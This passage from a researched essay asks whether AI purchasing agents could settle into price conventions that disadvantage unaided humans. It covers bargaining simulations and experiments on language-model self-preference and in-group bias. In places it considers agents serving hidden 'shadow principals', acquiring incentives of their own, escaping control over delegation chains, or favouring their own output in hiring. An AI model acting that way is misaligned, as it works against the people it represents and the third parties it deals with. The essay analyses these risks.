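| 1 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 20 |

The objection is exactly right only at λ = 0, where the convention moves 20 dollars from one person to another and people as a whole lose nothing. But it is nearly right when λ is small. With a leakage of 10%, the furniture maker still gets 18 of the 20 dollars that the sawmill owner loses.

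Most of the loss from leakage would occur even without a convention. At λ = 0.1, people lose 7 under the unequal split and would lose 5 under an even one. Leakage therefore matters more than the split to the total that people receive. Exclusion would make leakage worse. If the maker's agent stopped buying from people and bought the same timber through other agents, both sides' gains would leak and people would receive only 100 − 100λ.

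Principals have their own reason to keep leakage low. Once λ exceeds 2/7, or about 29%, the maker's share of the 70 falls below 50. A maker that could have got an even split by haggling in person would then have done better without the agent, ignoring the time the agent saves.

Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that agents may also serve developers, platforms or advertisers, whom they call "shadow principals". If a platform takes 10 of the furniture maker's 70 and pays it to shareholders, the owner no longer receives all of the agent's gain. But the money still reaches people, so it isn't leakage and λ remains zero.

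In Project Deal, λ was about as close to zero as possible, since gains and losses went into the participants' gift cards. The closest thing to an exception was 19 ping-pong balls, bought by an agent whose user, an employee, had told it that it could buy itself a present for less than 5 dollars. Anthropic now keeps the balls in its office on the agent's behalf. Leakage could become more serious if people lost control over long chains of delegation or if agents acquired incentives of their own. This possibility also underlies a disagreement between the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano over automated companies.

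### Losses that remain at zero leakage

A transfer harms whoever pays for it, even when every dollar reaches a person. The sawmill owner is worse off even though the furniture maker gains exactly what she loses, and if she is the poorer of the two, the money probably mattered more to her. LaCroix makes the general point that a system can work perfectly for one group of principals at the expense of others, so he thinks one should always ask for whom an AI system is aligned.

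Critics can accept all this and say that the problem is then ordinary inequality, and they would be largely right. But "people with good agents against people without" describes a skill gap better than a class convention, which divides people with any agent from people with none. If the problem is a skill gap, the sawmill owner needs a good agent, and a poor one may leave her no better off, much as Haiku's clients in Project Deal did worse than Opus's. Under a class convention, even a mediocre agent would get her 50, provided that buyers' agents recognised it as one of their own kind.

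This also gives a way to tell the two apart. If a cheap agent that only passes on the sawmill owner's own messages raises her price from 930 to 950, the buyer was responding to the tag.

Some losses benefit no principal, because the deal fails when an agent claims 70 and a seller claims 50. Suppose 20% of unaided sellers insist on 50 while agents keep claiming 70. The agents' principals average 56 per attempted deal, which is still more than they would get from an even split. The sellers average 24, because four out of five get 30 and the fifth gets nothing. Compared with an even split, the principals gain 6 and the sellers lose 26, so people as a whole are 20 worse off even without any leakage.

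Real negotiators can make another offer after a refusal, so fewer deals would fail than in the demand game. Still, Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes a tournament between AI negotiators in which aggressive agents sometimes won strong terms but reached an impasse more often. A settled convention would avoid most of these failures, because people would know what to expect and give way. Deals would fail most often while the convention was forming or while people were trying to overturn it.

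Finally, agents may follow a convention that no principal chose. An owner's instructions can't cover every situation, which is why Imas compares a prompt to an incomplete contract. If the furniture maker writes only "buy good timber at a fair price", the agent has to work out what is fair. If it uses past prices, it will treat 930 as the normal price for a person's timber. One Project Deal participant said he wanted to be thought of as nice and not as a haggler. Even in a market full of such owners, agents could follow a convention that is harsh towards people if they learned it from past deals.

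Critics may answer that an owner who sees timber costs fall and leaves the agent alone has accepted the rule. That is a fair judgement about responsibility, but the owner may be no better off. The maker saves 20 dollars on each load of timber, but when a hotel chain's agent buys the maker's chairs, it presses the maker's salesman, who answers his own messages, in the same way. If the maker loses 20 dollars on each sale and makes as many sales as purchases, it gains nothing overall, and every failed deal leaves it worse off. It might well prefer a market in which agents treated everyone alike, but if it changed only its own purchasing agent, it would pay more for timber and get no more for its chairs. Under Article 7 of the Model Law, a court could still attribute each deal to a person or firm, even if none of them had wanted the pattern.

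## The objection that unequal conventions are an artifact of simple models

The idea of a 70/30 timber market comes from a simulation whose builders chose every feature, including the three possible claims, the tags that everyone can read and the way the agents learn. If small changes to these choices made the unequal outcomes disappear, the simulation would be poor evidence about AI agents or anyone else. Other researchers have since tried several such changes, and some of the changes prevented the unequal outcomes.

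### How the simulation runs

In the version with tags, Axtell and colleagues start 100 agents, half dark and half light, with random memories. In each period, the program arranges 50 deals between random pairs, so some agents deal twice and others not at all. Each agent keeps separate records of what dark and light opponents claimed, and uses them to choose its own claims. After each deal, the opponent's claim replaces the oldest one in the matching record. With probability ε (0.2 in these runs), an agent ignores its memory and claims 30, 50 or 70 at random. A third of these random claims are the best reply anyway, so real mistakes make up about 13% of claims.

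Four runs from different random starts led to four different societies.

| Periods | Dark against light | Dark against dark | Light against light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Even split | Even split | Even split |
| 150 | Even split | Even split | Fractious |
| 225 | Dark 70, light 30 | Even split | Even split |
| 260 | Dark 70, light 30 | Even split | Fractious |

The light agents do worst in the last run. They get 30 from dark agents and waste much of what they could have shared among themselves. Axtell and colleagues find this result particularly disturbing because every agent responds sensibly to what it remembers. But four runs can show that such societies are possible, not how often they form.

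### How long an unequal state lasts

A convention between the two groups would last forever without the random claims, but a long enough run of them can push agents over their thresholds and end it. In 1993 Young, one of the three modellers, published a method for working out which state such a society is in most of the time. The method compares how many random claims it takes to leave each state. When random claims are rare, the society spends nearly all its time in the state that is hardest to leave, which game theorists call stochastically stable.

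The payoff table shows why that state is the even split, since it takes more accidental claims to leave the even split than to leave the unequal convention. Suppose agents remember their last 20 encounters. Under the unequal convention, a dark agent remembers light opponents claiming only 30. If 6 of its last 20 light opponents claim 50 by accident, claiming 70 brings it an average of 49, while claiming 50 always brings 50, so it switches to 50. Under the even split, a light agent switches to claiming 30 only after 9 of its last 20 dark opponents claim 70 by accident.

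The next table gives the chance that one agent's memory contains enough accidents at a given moment, if everyone else follows the convention. Each particular wrong claim has probability ε/3, and the calculation ignores other kinds of accident.

| Noise (ε) | 6 or more of 20, enough for a dark agent to stop claiming 70 | 9 or more of 20, enough for a light agent to start claiming 30 |
|---|---|---|
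| 0.2 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 450,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 71 billion |

These are only the odds that one agent changes its claim, and others have to follow before a convention ends. Lower noise makes the accident that threatens equality even rarer relative to the one that threatens inequality, but it also makes both so rare that a society that starts out unequal may stay that way for a very long time. A longer memory also prolongs the wait. With 40 remembered encounters and noise of 0.2, a dark agent needs 12 accidents to change its claim, and the chance of that is about 1 in 140,000.

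Axtell and colleagues apply Young's method and conclude that equality within and between the groups is the only stochastically stable state, provided that memories are long and the population is large relative to memory length. The long memories and low noise that make equality dominant in the long run also make the population slow to reach it.

They timed how long a population of 10 agents without tags took to move from the fractious state to the even split. With noise of 0.1, the move took more than 100,000 periods on average when agents remembered 13 encounters, and about a million when they remembered 18. The time grew exponentially with both memory length and the number of agents. Since an agent makes about one deal per period, 100,000 periods would take 1,000 years for a sawmill owner who sells 100 loads a year. AI agents could trade much faster, but they could also remember far more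 than 18 deals.

Nobody has comparable figures for how long the class state lasts. Axtell and colleagues did not measure this because exits were too rare to study, even with 10 agents of each type and a memory of 10. At similar settings, the fractious state gave way to equality after a few thousand periods.

Such waits do not arise in every model of bargaining. Nax (2015) studied a different kind of learning, in which parties respond only to their own results, and found that the expected wait for almost equal splits is quadratic. Doubling the quantity that drives the wait makes it about four times as long, which is much slower than exponential growth.

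### Other ways of learning

The first serious challenge to the class result was an attempt to replicate it. Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues rebuilt the simulation in *New insights on the Emergence of Classes Model* and found the same kinds of state. But with the original 100 agents and memory of 20 encounters, classes never formed. The team contacted Axtell to check that it was using the same decision rule. Classes appeared only after it reduced the population and the memory, for example to 20 agents that each remembered 5 encounters, and they were still unusual.

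Poza and colleagues then had agents respond to the most common claim in their memory instead of weighing all their memories. Suppose an agent remembers nine claims of 30, eight of 50 and three of 70. Under the original rule it claims 50, which brings an average of 42.5, compared with 31.5 for claiming 70. Under the new rule it assumes that the next opponent will claim 30, so it claims 70. Agents using the new rule start claiming 70 much sooner, and classes formed much more often.

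Weisbuch made a larger change. His agents do not track what others claim. They keep a score *J* for each of their own three possible claims, based on the profit it has brought them. After each deal, the score of the claim they used becomes

new *J* = (1 − γ) × old *J* + profit,

where γ is the rate at which they forget. The other two scores just shrink by the factor 1 − γ. The agent then picks its next claim by a logit rule, which makes high-scoring claims more likely without ruling out the rest:

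probability of claim *j* = exp(β*J<sub>j</sub>*) / sum of exp(β*J*) over all three claims.

When β is small, the agent chooses almost at random, and when β is large, it nearly always repeats the choice that has had the highest payoff. Agents here experiment less once they succeed, whereas in the original simulation they experiment equally often whether or not they succeed.

With a large β, an unequal convention between tagged groups is stable in Weisbuch's model, whereas in Axtell and colleagues' model it gives way to equality, though only after a long time. But Weisbuch found that it never arises from unbiased random starts. When he started one group near neutral and varied where the other started, the second group ended up claiming 70 from the first only if it had leaned towards high claims from the beginning. He therefore thinks such a model can explain how discrimination persists after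 a war or an invasion, but not how it appears among equals.

This supports the critics' view of how unequal conventions begin but weakens their view of how long they last. A market of AI agents also need not start out neutral, since a slight bias in early purchasing agents could provide the initial bias that Weisbuch's model requires.

But his model has oddities too. In the version without tags, it is also stable for everyone to claim 30, even though this wastes 40 out of every 100. An agent that always gets its 30 hardly ever tries 50, so it doesn't find out that 50 would succeed. That would be a strange mistake for a purchasing agent that can read what others have paid.

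### Neighbours and regional norms

In these models anyone can meet anyone, whereas a sawmill tends to sell to the same few workshops. In *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices*, Poza, Santos and colleagues (2011) placed 100 tagged agents on a 10 × 10 grid where each could deal only with its eight neighbours. The agents replied to the claim they had met most often, a rule that itself favours classes. About 81% of 10,000 runs ended in some combination of the equal, unequal and fractious states known from the original model, so limiting agents to their neighbours did not remove any of those states. Because the 81% covers all of them together, it does not measure how often classes formed.

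In roughly another 8% of runs, small groups had no link to the rest and settled on their own norms. The remaining runs contained regional norms. Among agents with the same tag, one connected community might split evenly while the next stayed fractious. Agents on the border dealt with both sides and kept changing their claims, which stopped either pattern from spreading. Axtell and colleagues had expected local dealing to speed up change, because a switch in a small neighbourhood involves only a few agents. The grid runs suggest that such a switch may also fail to spread beyond that neighbourhood.

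In *Lattice Dynamics of Inequity*, Weisbuch (2018) put his own learning agents on a grid and got unequal splits without any tags. In some patches, agents that claimed 70 alternated with agents that claimed 30, like the squares of a chessboard. An agent whose four neighbours all claim 30 can keep claiming 70 without knowing what kind of agents they are.

When he added tags and started both groups alike, one group took the large share in some places and the other did elsewhere, so there was plenty of inequality but neither group was on top overall. One group dominated nearly the whole grid only when it started out leaning towards 70 and the other towards 30. The timber trade could follow the same pattern, with agents driving hard bargains with sawmill owners in one region while furniture makers who answer their own messages do well in another. People as a group would then lose much less than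 under a single convention.

### Which assumptions the result needs

The class result depends heavily on fixed, visible tags. *Fairness and Signaling in Bargaining Games*, a preprint by Popa-Wyatt, Muhlenbernd and colleagues, describes a model in which two groups, blue and red, divide 10 units by claiming 4, 5 or 6. Agents copied more successful members of their own group. In one version, each agent also had a 2% chance per round of copying the tag of an agent from either group. Fair outcomes became much more common, because red agents heading for the small share took on the blue tag and nobody could single them out any more.

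The result depended on which group could switch tags. When only the advantaged blue group could, its members adopted a mark that set them apart, and the inequality survived. In the timber trade, the sawmill owner might pass as an agent by using software that answers as fast as one. But this would stop working if agents started to show each other certificates that no person could obtain.

Unreliable tags also weakened unfair conventions. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues gave blue agents 3 units when a deal failed and red agents nothing, then varied how often each group displayed the other's tag. With perfectly reliable tags, 72% of runs ended in a convention that favoured blue. When blue agents looked red a quarter of the time, only 10% did. Blue agents make high claims against agents that look red, so if one of those agents is actually blue and also claims high, the deal fails.

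Noise in the red tag had less effect. The share of runs that favoured blue was still 56% when red agents looked blue a quarter of the time and 46% when they did half the time. It fell to 6% only when they looked blue three quarters of the time. If agents correspond to blue and people to red, occasionally passing as agents would therefore protect people less than confusion among the agents about who is an agent.

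**Three possible claims.** Unequal equilibria exist however many claims are possible, but the number of possible claims affects how long they last. Suppose agents can claim any whole number and have settled on 70 for dark agents and 30 for light agents. If more than 1 in 70 light agents claim 31, a dark agent does better to claim 69. If more than 1 in 30 dark agents claim 71, a light agent does better to claim 29. The side with more to lose from a failed deal gives way sooner, so small accidents tend to move the split towards the middle. With only three possible claims, a dark agent has to give up 20 at once, which is worthwhile only if far more light agents resist.

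Very unequal splits are fragile even with three claims. When Weisbuch lowered the small share in his grid model, the unequal patches began to collapse below 30, and below 25 every agent claimed half. In the payoff table, a light agent under a 90/10 split does better to claim 50 once more than 20% of dark agents would accept that. Under a 70/30 split, more than 60% would have to accept it. These models therefore support worries about moderate losses more than worries about people getting almost nothing.

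The result doesn't depend on assuming equal power, and dropping that assumption usually makes matters worse. Without a fallback, an agent gains by pressing only if more than 71% of people give way. If the furniture maker can buy elsewhere, and so still gets 20 when a deal fails, pressing becomes worthwhile at 60%. Between equals, luck decides which group comes out ahead. When power is unequal, Popa-Wyatt and colleagues found that the group with the better fallback usually wins, and more often as its advantage grows.

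The same arithmetic shows how having other buyers can help the sawmill owner. With no other buyer, she does better to give way once more than 40% of agents press. If she can gain 20 from another buyer after a failed deal, she should hold out until 67% of agents press. If she can gain more than 30 elsewhere, she should never give way. The convention can therefore persist when people have alternatives, but only if most people's alternatives are poor.

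Simple models also leave out communication. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues cite work by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which agents exchange signals before they bargain. In a single population, this virtually ensures fair conventions. With two visible groups, talk between buyer and seller may help less, because the sawmill owner's claim that she won't go below 950 is hard to believe. Talk among sawmill owners threatens the convention more, because it could help them reach the share, about 29%, that must hold out together to overturn it.

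The models leave out law, which is fairly realistic at present for low prices that a seller has accepted. If regulators could enforce a rule that agents must ignore whether a counterpart is a person or an AI, the convention would end, because agents could no longer treat people differently.

### People with coloured labels

The simulations could all be wrong about how real bargainers behave, so it helps to check them against an experiment with people. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, randomly labelled half of their players red and the other half blue. The players then played the Hawk–Dove game, in which each player either acts aggressively or yields. An aggressive player does well against one who yields, but two aggressive players both do badly. A discriminatory convention evolved in which one colour did better than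 the other.

Neither colour began with an advantage from war or inherited bias, so the experiment counts against the idea that class conventions always need a biased beginning. It is a weaker challenge to Weisbuch's result than it may seem, because discrimination arises more easily in the Hawk–Dove game than in the demand game, which has a stable even split. In the Hawk–Dove game, players who both yield share the gain, but either could then do better by turning aggressive. Labels give the players a way to settle who should yield, which they would otherwise have to work out on every round.

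Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis later gave the same players a third option, cooperation. Players with the disadvantaged colour cooperated with one another most of the time, while those with the advantaged colour did not. This is the reverse of the 260-period run, in which the upper class was united and the lower class fought among themselves. The experimenters explain the players' behaviour with a modified version of the economist Matthew Rabin's 1993 theory of fairness. Simulated agents that only maximise their expected payoff have no sense of fairness, so models built from them may underestimate how well disadvantaged people can organise.

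### Is "how little it takes" enough?

Cailin O'Connor's book *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019) offers a modest defence of the models. As Popa-Wyatt and colleagues summarise it, inequity of this kind requires tags, the ability to treat people differently according to their tags, and learning, but it does not require prejudice, differences in ability or a plan. On this defence, the models leave out most of a real market but still show how little it takes for unfairness to arise.

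The defence is an effective reply to the view that AI agents could treat people worse only if somebody made them hostile. Reformers can also use it to decide where to intervene, since O'Connor argues that disrupting any of the three conditions can disrupt the inequity. Weisbuch's grid is a partial exception because unequal splits formed there without tags, though they did not amount to a class system.

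Showing that an outcome can happen isn't enough to support a claim about risk, because risk also depends on how likely the outcome is. That likelihood varies widely across the models. Classes never formed when Poza and colleagues used the original settings, or when Weisbuch started from unbiased conditions. With reliable tags and unequal power, an unfair convention formed in 72% of the runs by Popa-Wyatt and colleagues. A forecaster could get almost any probability by choosing among these models, so the choice would need evidence from real markets.

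The evidence would have to show whether agents start with a bias against people, how reliably they can recognise a person, who has the better alternative when a deal fails, and whether they weigh all past deals or act on the most common one. If agents do start with a bias, the critics' best results are much less relevant, because they explain how inequality begins among equals. Axtell and Weisbuch disagree about whether an established unequal convention is permanent, but in both of their models it can outlast the people who live under it.

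## Whether AI agents treat humans and machines differently today

In Weisbuch's model, an unequal convention formed only when one group leaned towards high claims from the start, so it matters whether today's AI agents are already biased against people. To test this, some researchers vary only the prose of an offer, without identifying the counterpart, while others tell a language model what kind of counterpart it faces. People did worse when the prose was the only sign that they were human.

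### A preference for machine-written text

Laurito and colleagues took 109 products from an online shop, each with a human-written advertisement. GPT-4 reduced each advertisement to a plain list of features, and a language model then wrote a new advertisement from the list and the product's title. A model received both versions, with the kind of request a shopper might type, and had to recommend one product. Two parallel experiments used the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and the plot summaries of 250 films.

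The models might have favoured machine-written text because it was better. To check this, Laurito and colleagues had 13 research assistants choose between human-written and machine-written versions without knowing which was which. If the machine-written text was better, they reasoned, people should tend to prefer it too. They therefore counted as bias only how much more often the models chose machine-written text than people did.

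| Item | Writer of the machine text | Share of people's choices that went to it | Share of models' choices that went to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products and moderate for papers. For films, it is moderate with GPT-4's summaries and absent with GPT-3.5's. The human figures are the weak point because only six assistants judged each type of item, and none was a real customer. Laurito and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary. A model might also respond to something informative in a text that people overlook, in which case part of the gap would reflect good judgement.

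Some models also tended to pick whichever text came first. Llama 3.1 did so in 73% of its choices between products, and GPT-4 in 73% of its choices between films. Because each pair appeared in both orders, this favoured neither kind of text, but it pulled the measured preference towards 50%. Laurito and colleagues point out that if a model takes the first text 80% of the time regardless of content and picks the machine's text in 90% of the remaining cases, it picks the machine's text only 58% of the time overall. The order effect may hide part of the preference in some models. The size of the effect is unclear for GPT-3.5, because the article gives about 69% for products in the text and 47% in a table.

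A high percentage in a forced choice doesn't mean the preference is strong. If two loads of timber look equally good, an agent will choose the machine-written offer every time, whether it would pay one dollar extra for it or 20. We therefore can't calculate a price gap for the sawmill owner from the result for products.

All five models that made these choices are old. The GPT-4 version dates from late 2023, and OpenAI has replaced it several times since. Newer models write differently and were trained differently, so their preferences could be weaker or stronger.

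Hiring is a more realistic setting, because many applicants now use language models to polish their résumés and employers use them to screen applications. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang controlled for content quality and still found that models consistently preferred résumés they had written themselves. The bias against human-written résumés ranged from 67% to 82%, depending on the model.

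Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés. If 10 of every 100 self-written résumés made the shortlist, 12 to 16 of every 100 written with the employer's model would. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

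### Why favouring a style is not yet favouring a class

The sawmill owner could escape this kind of bias against her prose by having a language model rewrite her advertisement, even though she would still be an unaided person. Under a class convention, the rewrite would help only if it led buyers' agents to mistake her for a machine.

A cheap agent that only passed on a person's own messages could help her if other agents followed a class convention, but not if they simply preferred machine-written prose. A researcher could separate the two explanations by varying the writer and the sender of each message independently.

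In the hiring study by Xu and colleagues, the models preferred résumés they had written themselves to those written by people or by other models. Applicants who used the employer's model could therefore have an advantage over those who used a different model, as well as over those who wrote their own résumés.

If one model wrote most sellers' offers and also judged them for most buyers, a preference for its own style would have nearly the same effect as a preference for machine-written text. Either way, the main losers would be people who wrote their own offers.

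Language models can favour machine-written prose when the author is unidentified, but naming the author can reverse that preference. When they judge creative work, they tend to mark down pieces presented as machine-made, and do so more strongly than human judges.

Developers can reduce a style preference on their own because it is a bias, not a convention. Xu and colleagues cut the bias by more than half with simple measures that targeted the models' ability to recognise their own writing. This suggests that the preference depends partly on recognition, which would be hard to explain if the models were only rewarding better résumés.

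### Favouring one's own group

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested 77 language models for intergroup bias by having them complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have only learned to predict text, favoured the group that "we" referred to and disparaged outsiders. Only some of the models further trained to follow instructions or to give answers that people prefer did the same. These results come from sentence completion, which is a very different task from dividing money.

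Wang and colleagues studied decisions instead of sentences, using a method that psychologists have used on people since the 1970s. They put 64 simulated agents into two groups that differed only in name. An agent then divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Columns at one end favoured the first recipient, those at the other end favoured the second, and those in the middle were close to neutral. Three versions of the table differed in how much one recipient lost for each point the other gained.

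The agents' choices between two recipients from the same group served as the baseline for even-handed treatment. When only one recipient came from an agent's own group, the agent's choices shifted in that recipient's favour. The shift was statistically significant in all three versions of the table.

When Wang and colleagues then described everyone in the other group as human, the favouritism disappeared. Choices moved back to the middle columns, and the remaining differences were no longer significant. The agents gave supposed humans about as much as they gave their own group. Supposed humans did better than unfamiliar agents, because the human label protected them from the bias that agents outside the group faced.

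This result favours people and is the most direct evidence on the question in these experiments, but it has limits. "Human" was only a word in the prompt, and no person took part. The agents were dividing points between others and had no principal who would profit from a harsher split. They might also have treated the exercise as a test of fairness towards people, which a price negotiation over timber does not resemble.

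The protection was also fragile, because the favouritism could return when Wang and colleagues made agents doubt that the other group was human. They think the models learned from human writing to favour insiders, and also learned a separate norm of treating people fairly, which restrains the favouritism only when the agent recognises a person. If they are right, how the purchasing agent treats the sawmill owner depends on whether it believes her when she says she is human, a claim any seller's software could also make.

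#### How small a cue is enough

Lee simulated social exchanges among 20 agents in two groups, Kappa and Tilon. One agent met two others in consecutive turns, with identical trust scores for both. It complimented the agent from its own group but only acknowledged the one from the other group.

Agents normally saw the group labels up to 21 times per turn, because a list of trust scores repeated them. When Lee removed the labels from the list, so that agents saw only their own group and their partner's, all six models still favoured their own group. Between 34% and 80% of the original effect on trust remained, depending on the model. In a repeat of the simulation that recorded the agents' reasons, group names appeared in 7% to 31% of those reasons when the labels were visible and in about 1% or less when the labels were hidden.

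Lee's abstract gives the difference in how agents treated the two groups as 5 to 16 percentage points per turn, but the main text gives 6 to 30. The ranges appear to come from different conditions. With visible labels and no scarcity, the largest difference for each model ranged from 6.3 points for OLMo 2, which cooperated slightly more often with its own group, to 30.1 points for Qwen3, which gave far more bare acknowledgements to the other group. The 5 to 16 range matches the tables for the scarcity condition without OLMo 2, whose largest difference there was half a point.

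Those percentages describe the models' own choices, but the gap in trust also depends on the simulation's rules. Lee estimates that about half of the amplification came from the rule that a friendly act raises the recipient's trust as well as the actor's. The same choices would have produced a smaller gap if trust had grown on only one side or faded over time.

Each pair of agents also interacted very little in the simulation. Only one of the 20 agents acted each turn, so an agent addressed any particular partner only once or twice in 500 turns. Whether the gap would keep growing in a real market depends on how traders there build up and lose trust.

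Scarcity did not make any of the six models significantly more biased, although theories of human group conflict predict more hostility when resources are short. In this third condition, each agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its turns. The trust gap fell from 0.100 to 0.062 for Qwen3 and from 0.033 to 0.009 for Llama 3.1. The limit may explain part of the drop for Qwen3, because it left fewer chances to favour anyone. It can hardly explain the drop for Llama 3.1, which mostly gave compliments, because the limit did not apply to those.

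The models were small, open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Lee notes that the larger commercial models are trained much more intensively in how to behave, which could suppress this kind of favouritism or change its form. The labels were also meaningless, so the result can't show whether "human" would work like "Kappa" or trigger the restraint that Wang and colleagues found.

The two simulations suggest that people may fare worst when agents have partial or doubtful information about who is human. Lee's agents showed no favouritism when they could not see anyone's group, and Wang and colleagues' agents showed none when they were confident that the other group was human. Favouritism appeared when agents could see two groups but did not know or did not believe that one was human. To protect the sawmill owner, a marketplace could either conceal whether each seller is human or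 a machine, or verify it reliably. Showing a label that agents had learned to distrust might leave her worse off than either option.

### Naming the opponent

Agents can also treat humans differently because they expect humans to behave differently. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested this with a game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins.

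If everyone guessed at random, the average would be 50 and the best guess would be about 33. Players who expect others to work this out should guess 22, and players who expect others to take that step too should guess about 15. Repeating this reasoning without end leads to 0, the game's Nash equilibrium. A player's guess therefore shows how many steps of reasoning they expect from the others.

Kim gave the game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the opponents described as humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you", 50 times for each description. Twenty-one models guessed clearly lower against AI than against humans, and their typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI. The other seven were mostly older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5, which guessed 50 against everyone.

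Kim interprets the pattern as a sign of self-awareness and says that the models rank themselves above other AIs and other AIs above humans. A simpler reading is that the models predicted human behaviour well. People's most common guesses lie between about 22 and 33. If the average is 30, the winning number is 20, and a model that guessed 0 would lose. The models had no real opponents, so the different guesses left nobody worse off.

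The evidence that models give copies of themselves special treatment is thin. Across all 21 models, typical guesses were only about one point lower when the opponents were described as similar to the model. Twelve of the models already typically guessed 0 against other AIs, so they could go no lower.

The experiment shows that many models play differently depending on whether they face humans or AI, even when they aren't prompted to favour one side. The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were new when Kim collected the data in October 2025. It is less clear how this behaviour would affect prices. An agent that expects people to reason fewer steps ahead might press them harder because it thinks they will overlook better options. It might also offer them an even split because it expects people to reject an unfair offer even at a cost to themselves.

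Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, studied how models treat copies of themselves, using a public goods game. Two players each receive 10 points a round for 20 rounds and decide how much to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60%, and the players split it equally, so each point a player contributes returns 0.8 to that player and gives 0.8 to the other. Their combined total is highest if both contribute everything, but each can gain individually by holding back.

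Long and Teplica told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing themselves. The second message was false in the first two of their three studies, where GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The choice of message changed contributions by up to about 4 points a round, but models did not reliably contribute more when told they were playing themselves.

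When both players were told to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 points less against a supposed copy of itself, but when both were told to maximise their own payoff, it contributed about 3 points more. The other models except Llama 4 broadly followed this pattern. Long and Teplica suspect that the models expected an opponent with similar abilities to reason as they would, though the models rarely mentioned this in their written reasoning.

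Much of the effect disappeared in the second study, when the researchers rephrased the rules, stopped reminding the models of the opponent's identity every round and no longer asked for reasons. GPT-4o's reduction under the collective instructions shrank from 2.3 points to 0.5, and its increase under the selfish instructions fell from 3 points to an insignificant 0.1.

The third study had each model play three real copies of itself. With collective instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more when it knew the others were copies, whereas it had tended to contribute less in the earlier studies. Qwen3 also contributed more when it knew this, but under selfish instructions. GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

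These results count against models having a stable loyalty to their own kind. An agent that favoured copies of itself would have contributed more to them under most wordings, and these models did not. Long and Teplica had no condition with human opponents, so they could not compare how the models treat copies with how they treat people.

### How people treat AI counterparts

People also treat machines differently from humans, often less generously. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, describe an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which 3,552 participants played standard economic games against a human or a language model. One was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. When participants knew that their opponent was a language model, they were less trusting, cooperative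 and fair, and they coordinated less well.

This casts doubt on the fourth premise of the case for concern, that people adapt by asking agents for less. If people feel less obliged to be fair to a machine, they may start by asking it for more. Under the demand game's payoffs, agents would do better to claim less once more than 40% of people claimed 70 from them. The result could be an unequal convention that favours people.

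People who coordinate poorly with agents will see more of their deals fail, and a purchasing agent that can choose between sellers may go to those it can reach agreement with. Participants in an experiment can also be tough with a machine because they lose only a small sum if the deal fails, while a sawmill owner who depends on one buyer has more to lose.

Nobody yet knows why people behave differently towards AI. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) proposes that people may judge an AI's conduct by different norms. In its first experiment, participants rated how appropriate it was for a language model to divide money in various ways on someone's behalf, and for a person to make the same divisions. A second experiment did the same for rejecting someone else's offer.

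The norm matters because people dislike departures from it. If the sawmill owner thinks that a firm's agent ought to offer an even split, a price of 930 dollars will annoy her and she may refuse it. If she thinks that purchasing agents normally drive hard bargains, she may accept the same price without resentment. Her idea of what is normal for a machine would then help keep an unequal convention in place.

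Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' study also tended to hand their decisions over to a language model when their opponent would not find out. If this habit spreads to trade, fewer people will deal for themselves, so fewer will be exposed to a convention against those who do. Those still exposed would mostly be people who can't afford an agent or don't want one.

### How far the second premise holds

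The second premise of the case for concern has two parts, and the evidence for them differs. The first part, that AI agents treat humans and machines differently, is well supported for language models in artificial tasks. Kim's models changed their guesses when their counterparts were human, and Wang and colleagues' agents stopped favouring their own group under the same condition.

The evidence is mixed on whether the difference works against people, for instance because agents claim more from them. Models preferred machine-written text to writing by unaided people, but they were responding to the prose, and sometimes they favored only their own. When a prompt stated clearly that the counterparts were human, agents treated them as well as they treated their own group.

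None of these experiments reproduced the situation in the timber trade, where an agent bargains on a principal's behalf with counterparts it knows to be human or machine. The difference could matter because a purchasing agent told to cut costs has a reason to override a norm of fairness that an agent dividing points between two strangers lacks. Agents might still follow the norm under such instructions, but experiments without a principal can't show whether they would.

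The size of a bias matters as well as its direction. Suppose Lee's largest difference, 30 percentage points, carried over to bargaining, so that agents claimed 70 from people in 30% of deals and 50 in the rest. People who held out for 50 would average 35, compared with 30 if they gave way. If each seller judged by her last 20 deals, about one in nine would, by chance, have met enough harsh claims for giving way to look better. That share is far below the 71% at which an unbiased agent would gain by claiming 70. A bias of this size could cost people money in individual deals, but it probably could not set off a class convention by itself unless many sellers already had poor alternatives.

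## Whether groups of AI agents settle into conventions unaided

In Axtell and colleagues' simulation, classes formed among unbiased agents because each agent responded to what others had done, and these responses reinforced one another. AI agents could therefore reach an unequal convention even if developers removed every bias from their models, as long as the agents learn from past deals roughly as the simulated ones did. Experiments with groups of language-model agents test part of this claim. The groups often settle on a shared pattern without direction, but nearly all the experiments use games in which every player wants the same thing.

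### How AI agents differ from the agents in the models

| | Agents in the bargaining models | AI agents in trade |
|---|---|---|
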